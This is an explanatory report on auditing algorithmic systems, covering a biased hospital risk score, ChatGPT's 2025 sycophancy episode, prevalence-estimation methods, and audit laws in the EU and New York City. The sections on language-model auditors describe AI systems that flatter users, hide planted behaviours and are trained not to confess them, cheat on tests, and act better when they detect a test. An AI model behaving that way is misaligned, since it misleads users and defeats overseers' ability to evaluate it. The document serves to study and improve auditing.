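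The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for its programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score.

The reason was that the tool predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year and used it as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on possible causes, including difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, and one sees specialists regularly at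 a cost of $9,000 while the other lives far from a clinic and receives only $7,200 worth of care. A tool that predicts costs perfectly will rate the second patient as needing less help.

The tool was nearly fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The maker could have compared predicted with actual costs for millions of patients and found almost nothing wrong.

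A test like the one used for Apple Card would have missed the bias too. The tool did not use race, so two patients with identical insurance data always got identical scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by taking patients with the same score and checking how ill they were. For a credit card, the equivalent would be to check how reliably women and men with the same limit repaid. The regulator's report does not mention such a check.

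To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second figure is probably higher than any real tool could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a tool would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, using the same method to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and nearly twice that share, 26.7 per cent, when it predicted chronic illnesses.

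Doctors corrected very little of the bias. They could enrol patients with scores below the automatic cutoff, and they had information about their patients that the tool lacked. Yet 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

After completing the study, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers began working unpaid with the maker on a better version, though they admit that other developers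 might not respond so well.

No public complaint preceded this measurement. Without the hospital's records, the bias might have remained unknown, because neither a patient nor an outsider with black-box access could have compared scores with illnesses on this scale.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it uncritically praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

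OpenAI had far more information than its users before the launch, and most of it was reassuring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and that the small group of people who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The company launched the new version because of the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

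OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also used these ratings, so the company was partly checking for flattery with a measure that flattery can raise. A larger test of the same kind would probably have had a smaller margin of error but produced the same wrong result.

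The users' examples were therefore a better guide than the company's measurements. They showed a fault that mattered, and users needed no special access to see it. But the examples could not show how often ChatGPT flattered its users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, or whether the fault was limited to one update.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, addressed the second question by testing 11 leading models. They used three sets of prompts: general requests for advice, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and thousands of statements about harmful actions, including deceitful and illegal ones (Stanford, 2026). The researchers counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done and compared this with human responses.

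On the requests for advice and the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than humans did. This is a relative figure, so if people endorsed the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. On the statements about harmful actions, the models endorsed the user 47 per cent of the time. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a Reddit post about litter in a place without bins. A popular human answer explained that the bins were missing because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, which the person asking would not have wanted to hear.

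Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how flattery affects those who receive it. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This helps to explain why OpenAI's A/B tests looked so good.

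The study broadened the complaint from one faulty update to chatbots in general, a problem that withdrawing the update could not have solved. The 49 per cent figure doesn't measure how common flattery is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts and many conversations with chatbots involve no personal advice. It also depends on the human baseline, and strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend. The study did not compare the withdrawn update with the version before it, so it can't show how much worse the update was. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter people either more or less.

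## Methods that search more widely and measure how common a failure is

ChatGPT's users noticed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and researchers later found it in 11 models, but nobody learned how often it occurred in ordinary conversations. Auditors can get closer to such a figure if they separate the search for a problem from its measurement. In the search, they can use any evidence, including screenshots and hunches, though most hunches will be wrong. They then test one hypothesis on a sample that represents actual use, with a metric and a baseline fixed beforehand. The sample must contain new cases, because a hypothesis will almost always fit the cases that suggested it.

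### From one complaint to an estimate

Suppose many employers now share the imaginary hospital group's filter, and it processed 400,000 applications last year. After the nurse posts her rejection, auditors ask for similar cases and receive 40. In 31 of them, the applicant's CV had two columns. The auditors resubmit the nurse's CV in a single column, and the filter accepts it. They also test career breaks, foreign diplomas and unusually long CVs, which make no difference. They hypothesize that the filter often fails to read jobs listed in a second column.

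To find out how common the failure is, the auditors write a plan before they look at anything else:

- A failure is a rejection for lack of experience that the CV does show.
- The baseline is the judgment of two recruiters who read each CV separately, with a third to settle disagreements.
- The metric is the number of failures as a share of all applications.
- The sample is 2,000 applications drawn at random from last year's log.

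The recruiters find 24 failures, so the estimated prevalence is 1.2 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different number, and the auditors should report a range. The Wilson interval works well for rare failures:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.012), n is the sample size (2,000), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, or about 3,200 to 7,100 of the year's applications. Of the 24 failures, 20 involved two-column CVs, which make up a tenth of the log. The hypothesis therefore holds, though the other four failures had some other cause.

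The auditors can also use what they learned in the search to make the measurement more precise. Suppose they sample 500 two-column CVs and 1,500 others, and find 51 failures in the first group and three in the second. The failure rates are 10.2 and 0.2 per cent. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all applications gives 0.1 × 10.2 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent again, but the interval narrows to roughly 0.9 to 1.6 per cent.

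Mistakes by the recruiters could still spoil the result. If they wrongly marked one in 200 correct decisions as a failure, about ten of the 24 failures would be false. Rechecking all 24 takes an afternoon and removes most of that risk.

This design saves auditors from collecting thousands of cases for every hunch. It still needs the log, which usually only the filter's owner or a regulator can supply. An auditor without the log could recruit job seekers before they apply and follow what happens to them, but the result would depend on who signed up. The search is still biased, because only people who had recognised a failure sent in a case. The random sample helps a little, because the recruiters reading it may notice a failure that nobody complained about. That failure would be a new hypothesis and would need its own sample.

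### Tools that give structure to users' reports

Users are a good source of hypotheses, but a user who wants to show that a system goes wrong across thousands of cases would normally have to judge them all. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this work with a web tool called IndieLabel. They tested it on Perspective API, a program that publishers use to score how toxic comments are and to flag or reject them.

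Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a user can audit Perspective API with a tool called IndieLabel. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", including some close to the line between toxic and acceptable, where people disagree most. IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how the same user would rate a much larger set. It uses collaborative filtering, the method shops use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Here it compares the user with the people whose individual ratings went into the system's training data. The user then picks a topic, sees where the predicted ratings differ from Perspective API's scores, and chooses examples for a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

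Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found the same kinds of problem as earlier expert audits, and some that experts had rarely reported. For example, Perspective API gave low toxicity scores to veiled hate and high scores to slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. It also flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

IndieLabel greatly reduces the number of comments a user has to label, but it relies on predictions of the user's opinions about the rest. Two people may agree about 20 comments and disagree about a reclaimed slur that appeared in none of them, and a user's own experience matters most in such cases. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that a neural version of collaborative filtering was of limited use for predicting individual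 ratings. Users should therefore rate every comment in their report themselves. The tool also needs a dataset that records who gave which rating, which may not exist for a hiring filter.

A user's disagreement with a system's score also doesn't prove that the system is wrong. The participants disagreed among themselves about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. A majority vote is a poor way to settle such questions. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing, and warned that the majority can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. If only two reviewers in ten recognise a coded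 insult, a majority vote will not flag it. The interviewees also found it hard to recruit people with relevant experience, and to guide them without steering them towards what the company already suspected.

In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues describe a public version of IndieLabel that sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database. In a trial of WeAudit, a 2025 platform that guides users through an audit and is designed to make their findings useful to AI developers, users tried about five sets of prompts for each report they filed. Each extra attempt makes a false alarm more likely, so reports should also list the attempts that found no problem.

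### Donated conversations

Some failures are visible only to someone who knows what the user wanted. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets people donate ChatGPT conversations. The user pastes a link to the conversation, describes its purpose and how it went, and rates it from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable.

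Of the 194 conversations, 45 (23 per cent) failed by the students' own standards, even though the students seemed satisfied overall, with an average rating of 4.19. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the student had not got what they wanted. The most common failure, found in 15 conversations, was that ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant. One student asked 16 follow-up questions, rated the conversation 4 and noted that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. Few of these failures would look striking in a screenshot, and a company that looked only at the ratings would have missed many of them.

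The pilot cost little, since the students' only reward was a raffle for six $50 gift cards. But the students chose which conversations to report, so the 23 per cent does not measure how common failures are. If they were three times as likely to report a failed conversation as a successful one, the true failure rate would be about 9 per cent. If they were half as likely, it would be about 38 per cent. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding an option that automatically captures a random fraction of a user's conversations. Researchers could then use the reports to form hypotheses and the random sample to measure how common failures are. People who agree to this would still differ from other users. Users also cannot report errors they do not notice, so the researchers treat their count of seven conversations with factual errors as a minimum.

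### Reading incident counts against use

Where nobody can draw a sample, incident records may still show whether a problem is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone counting incidents should first answer four questions: among whom, exposed to what, how many events, and in what period? For the filter, the question might be, "Among people who applied for jobs last year and whose CVs the filter read, how many did it reject for lacking experience they had?"

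The analyst then estimates the number of events and the amount of exposure separately for two periods. Suppose people posted 20 screenshots of the filter's mistake in a year with 10 million applications, and 30 in the next year with 30 million. The count rose, but the rate of posted mistakes fell by half, from two per million applications to one. The true failure rate also fell by half if affected applicants were equally likely to post in both years, even if only one failure in 50 ever became public. If press coverage had doubled the share who posted, the true rate would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

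Mengesha and colleagues sort the results into four categories:

| | Exposure is growing | Exposure is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

They also rank the evidence, with direct measurement by an authoritative source first, estimates pieced together from partial sources second, and expert judgment third. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. This rule is useful because giving no estimate is better than giving an unsupported one. Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm is of the second kind. The result was "mitigating", but with a 10 per cent chance of "escalating" and a 32 per cent chance of being too uncertain to classify.

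The method is cheap because it uses existing records, but any change in how people report failures affects its results, and the exposure figures often come from the companies themselves. It works badly for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attacks and most failed attempts go unreported. The method also misses failures that rise and fall within a single period. An annual comparison would not have picked out the flattering version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to withdraw after a few days.

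### Programs that act as users

Automation can replace some of the people in an audit. Sock puppets have done this for years, but with crude personalities. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, used language models to write more detailed personas, each with a weekly schedule and a browsing history. A user who suspects that an advertisement appeared because of their age can generate young, middle-aged and old versions of the same persona. The system loads each version's data into a browser, collects the advertisements and uses a language model to judge which age group each one seems to address.

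In a test with 205 websites and 805 advertisements, the system identified advertisements with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Very different personas received clearly different advertisements and similar personas received similar ones, so the differences were not just noise. In a study with 15 people, participants could test their suspicions without technical help.

This saves the cost of recruiting participants, but expert reviewers noticed some stereotyping in the personas. If a language model gives every old persona an interest in gardening, the advertiser may be responding to the gardening rather than to their age. A language model also classifies the intended audience of each advertisement, and it may have the same stereotypes as the model that wrote the personas. Because the versions of a persona differ mainly, but not only, in one attribute, they are weaker evidence of a cause than two CVs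 with different first names.

Simulated users can also mislead when their behaviour is too simple. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes how the *Wall Street Journal* ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok in 2021. One that lingered on sad videos received "a deluge of depressing content" within half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment later that year but did not find the effect. Bots also usually run in a computer's browser, while most people use TikTok on a phone.

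The best approach is to search for failures with simulated users and then measure how common they are among real users. Platforms can make these measurements far better than outsiders can. Twitter ran a randomised experiment on several million users and found that its timeline favoured right-wing parties' content in six of seven countries. Outsiders can approximate such measurements with data donated by users, if the donors are reasonably representative.

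### Language models as auditors

Chatbots can respond to almost anything, so a fixed list of questions covers little of what they do. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to write and run the tests. A person supplies a "seed", a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model simulates the user and any software tools over several turns, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea with "only minutes of hands-on effort", though reading the results properly takes longer.

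A developer's tests of its own models are not external audits, but anyone can use Petri. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over Petri's development in May 2026. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, shows how to choose the auditor, target and judge separately, so they can come from different companies.

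Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports tests with 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once on every target, which gave 362 conversations per target, and three judge models from different companies scored each conversation. The scores can be used to compare models that faced the same situations. As Anthropic acknowledges, they do not estimate prevalence, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". To estimate prevalence, an auditor would have to draw the situations from real conversations.

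To find out how much such auditors miss, researchers need models with known faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

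The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for a text, had the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the continuations. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same technique was no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best black-box tools, so varied prompts helped more here than deeper access.

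Results also depended on how a model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the faults of a commercial product. The investigator was also a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might well find more.

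Repeating an automated audit is cheap, but it helps only if the auditor has some chance of finding the fault. The default agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. If runs are independent, two default runs would detect the deference about 46 per cent of the time. One run of each kind would detect it about 74 per cent of the time, and would still find the concern for animal welfare about 97 per cent of the time.

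Using different methods, and not just more runs, is the best answer to the objection that automated auditors share blind spots, but it is only a partial one. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's weaker overall result, 30.9 per cent, to its default seeds, which concentrated on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, but somebody still has to think of the situation for each one. Users' complaints could supply many situations that a safety researcher would not imagine.

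### False alarms and costs

Allowing ten guesses per run is generous. Each model had one planted behaviour, so most guesses in a successful run were wrong or repeated the right one. An auditor of a real product would not know which guesses were right and would have to check all ten. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated auditors of code and data, warns against quoting a detection rate without the false alarm rate. It recommends reading every flag the auditor raises on items known to be clean.

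The warning matters most for rare failures. Suppose a judge model catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound answers. Among 10,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 sound answers. More than two thirds of the flags are false, and the flagged share is 2.88 per cent, nearly three times the truth. If the auditor knows both rates, a simple formula corrects the figure:

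prevalence = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1 per cent. But the result is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the auditor used 1.5 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would be nearly 1.6 per cent. It is safer to have people read all 288 flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest to look for missed failures, which is still far less reading than all 10,000.

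Auditors can plant faults in a system to measure how often their tests miss failures and how often they raise false alarms. *AdaT²* (2026) tests chatbots that have to follow a written policy. It copied a chatbot, rewrote one passage of the copy's policy so that the copy would behave differently from the original, and checked whether the tests detected the difference. A test raises a false alarm if it reports a failure when the chatbot followed the policy. One researcher also reviewed by hand all 33 valid tests that the unaltered chatbot had apparently failed. Outsiders cannot plant faults in a company's product, but they can plant them in an open model and use the result as a rough guide.

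Automated audits can be very cheap when the data are already available. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), a language model agent examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, for $2.21 to $2.84 a run. A native speaker confirmed the problems it reported. The agent also produced a set of tests that run without a language model, so later checks cost even less. But nobody knows what share of the bad text it found, and on smaller portions of the data, natural variation can cause false alarms. The agent was reading a fixed dataset, which is easier than testing a product that may answer differently each time.

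### Systems that notice the test

A hiring filter can't distinguish a made-up CV from a real one, although its owner may recognise an auditor, as Humantic AI's staff did. But many language models can detect a test from its content and then behave better than usual, so an automated audit may make a model look safer than it is.

To make Petri's tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to remove implausible details and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message looks artificial. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47 per cent in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, but Anthropic had no firm evidence about this.

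Making the tests more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the temptations had become so subtle that some models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean a better model or a less effective test.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor access to system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In tests for reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, a measure of how realistic the tests seemed rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of cheating did not change significantly. That is reassuring about this one behaviour, but in some Claude models, less awareness of being tested has led to more misbehaviour. Outside auditors rarely have a company's deployment materials. Where they can get records of real use, they can avoid the problem of models recognising tests by sampling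 those records at random.

### Sharing results

Hugging Face promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format from the EvalEval Coalition, to help testers reuse one another's results. The format specifies what to record about each test and includes programs that check the records and convert results from popular testing software.

Full records also let others find mistakes in a test that the final scores don't reveal. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline customer service tasks because of how the organisers had built them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's organisers read their own logs, found that one scaffold had leaked data, and removed it. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40 per cent of runs.

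Sharing results lowers computing costs and some labour costs, but everyone who reuses them is limited to the tasks the original testers chose. If those testers didn't think to include two-column CVs, ten teams analysing their data won't find failures on them. Developers can also train on published tasks, deliberately or not, which makes their next model look better than it is. The usual protection is to keep some tasks secret, but Hugging Face cites a review which found that seven of 17 agent benchmarks had kept none secret.

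## Laws, funding and rights that could support systematic audits

To measure how common a failure is, an auditor usually needs records that only the system's owner has, and better testing methods do not give the auditor access to them. Some lawmakers have therefore made audits compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City requires yearly audits of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. Both requirements took effect in 2023.

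### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under Article 37 of the Act, a platform hires and pays its own auditor, who judges whether the platform meets each of its legal duties. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and in the last two cases the auditor must recommend changes. The platform must publish the audit report and its own report on what it will do about the recommendations.

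Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, which came out in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Meta (2024) reported that a team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours producing documents, answering requests and meeting the auditor of Facebook and Instagram. That total excludes the auditor's own hours but is still about 15 times the labour that went into repeating the TikTok audits.

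Little of this effort seems to have gone into testing algorithms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY's report on YouTube disclaims any assurance about the design and operation of the site's algorithms, and that KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY had also agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it relied on Meta's definitions where the law was vague. For example, Facebook must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling, but EY's report did not mention campaigners' complaints that this setting did not stay on after a user chose it.

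EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions that applied to Facebook, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding an opinion for this reason. An independent opinion would be most useful on these provisions.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compared how the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered three duties that involve algorithms. It found that even the same firm checked the same duty in different ways.

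| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform selects content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the platform identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
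| Allow no advertising based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved options | Pointed to contracts that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested whether forbidden keywords blocked an advertisement |

Such checks can miss easy ways round the rules. If a platform blocks advertisements that use the word "diabetes", an advertiser may still reach people with diabetes by targeting those who watch videos about blood sugar. The audit opinions were also inconsistent, so a platform could get a better result from a vague auditor than from a frank one. TikTok got negative opinions where KPMG admitted that it could not establish something, while YouTube got a positive one for an age check whose accuracy was not stated.

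The study covers only four reports, and their confidential annexes may describe more testing. But the public has to rely on the published versions. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors also run simulated users to see what the algorithms do.

### A strict auditor and its replacement

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on whether a platform had met its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found, for instance, basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommendation system. According to Albert, X refused to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. BDO withheld its opinion, as an industry group it belongs to advises auditors to do in many cases where the Commission is investigating.

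Of the 19 services, 17 kept their auditor for the second round. Google, for example, appointed EY again. The episode fits the evidence from other industries that clients who can choose an auditor tend to avoid strict ones. However, a change of auditor does not prove retaliation, and some other EU rules require one from time to time.

It also makes the second round harder to interpret. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG, itself one of the auditors, compared the 23 reports from 2025 with the previous year's. On individual duties, positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Platforms may have complied better, but auditors may also have become easier to satisfy. BDO gave X no negative opinions on individual duties, but still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations.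 For the same reason, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The methods were also still inconsistent, since only some reports explained how the auditor had tested each duty.

The 2026 reports show signs of progress on standards, although some had not appeared by 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a firmer standard than a platform's own definitions. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a self-declared age is no longer enough under the guidelines, so an auditor should find it harder to accept one, which EY did for Meta.

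Some auditors still give clearly negative opinions. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age verification. Pornhub had refused despite the first negative opinion, so a bad report may change little by itself. Solarova and colleagues were mainly concerned with how thoroughly auditors test algorithms, and none of this is evidence that the testing has improved.

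On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. An auditor could have publicly challenged the assessments, but EY gave no opinion on them in the first round. The finding came from the Commission's own investigation, and Meta can still contest it.

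### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Over the imaginary hospital group's full year, the ratio for women would be 0.86.

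The hospital group would not have to change anything after publishing this figure. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to do anything when an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 published audits in the first six months. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from that count without knowing how many employers use such tools.

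The state comptroller later reviewed how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurate its checks were (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The 17 instances are not proven violations, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city, but the gap suggests that the city's checks missed most of the problems.

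Applicants can't easily fill that gap. If an employer doesn't say it uses an automated tool, a rejected applicant has no reason to complain about one. The EU avoided part of this problem by naming the platforms that need an audit, so KPMG could report that two of them, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published one by December 2025. A public register of hiring tools would allow the same check in New York.

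Even an employer who obeys the law may publish figures that reveal little. Some tools give applicants a score instead of a decision, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores differ elsewhere in the range, and they show that it fails on real recruitment data. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and 500 of each score above the median, but the hospital group interviews only the top 200, who are 150 men and 50 women. The official ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, although men were three times as likely to get an interview.

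The rules also leave auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor gets access to the tool. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to help employers comply, list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's difficulties.

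### Proposals and the evidence for them

Reformers have proposed remedies for most of these weaknesses. The evidence for the remedies is uneven, and only one has been tested in a randomised experiment.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the auditee assigns and pays the auditor | Auditors want their client to rehire them | The Gujarat experiment, in another industry |
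| A pooled or public fund | Few people will pay for an audit that mostly benefits others | Mostly analogy, though auditors in Gujarat were paid from a common pool |
| Accreditation | Anyone can claim to be a competent auditor | Analogy with financial auditing |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Companies can sue auditors or close their accounts | Documented threats and bans, but no test of the remedy |
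| A channel for reporting flaws | Outsiders' reports stay scattered or reach nobody who can act | Analogy with software security, and mixed experience under the Digital Services Act |
| A duty to answer findings | Companies can ignore an audit | Mixed experience under the Digital Services Act |

One detailed plan, from Tech Policy Press, would have leading AI companies pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common audit fund, or by the plan's estimate roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, and replace them after a set period. Each repeat of the TikTok audits would cost perhaps $45,000 in labour, so $10 million would cover more than 200 audits of that size. But the money is meant for general-purpose AI, so an audit of the hospital group's filter would need another source, such as a public research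 grant.

The case for the fund rests partly on history. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that became the first TÜV, which now inspects cars and many other products. The example shows that an industry can organise its own inspectors, but not that a fund would uncover more faults in AI systems.

**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues want a programme that certifies auditors at several levels. A non-profit would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees financial auditors. Audits under the Digital Services Act give some reason for caution. The large accounting firms that audited platforms already work under strict professional rules, and they followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing, where an auditor can learn a lot by checking records and procedures.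 Accreditation will help only if it tests whether auditors can examine an algorithm's behaviour.

**Legal protection.** A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one for good-faith research and auditing that follows established best practice. It might have protected the researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled in 2021, but only if it covered bans as well as lawsuits. TikTok stopped an audit in Italy by closing the artificial accounts it used. A safe harbour would not give auditors any access that ordinary users lack.

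**Reporting flaws.** Software companies have long accepted private reports of security holes, which they can fix before the details become public. A similar channel for hiring tools could collect complaints from applicants who have never met. Someone reading the complaints could then notice a pattern, such as many of the CVs having two columns.

A legal duty to run such a channel does not guarantee that it works. The Digital Services Act already makes platforms accept reports of illegal content, decide on them promptly and explain how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43 per cent of the 2025 audit reports gave a negative opinion on whether platforms notified people promptly and told them how to appeal, the worst result for any duty.

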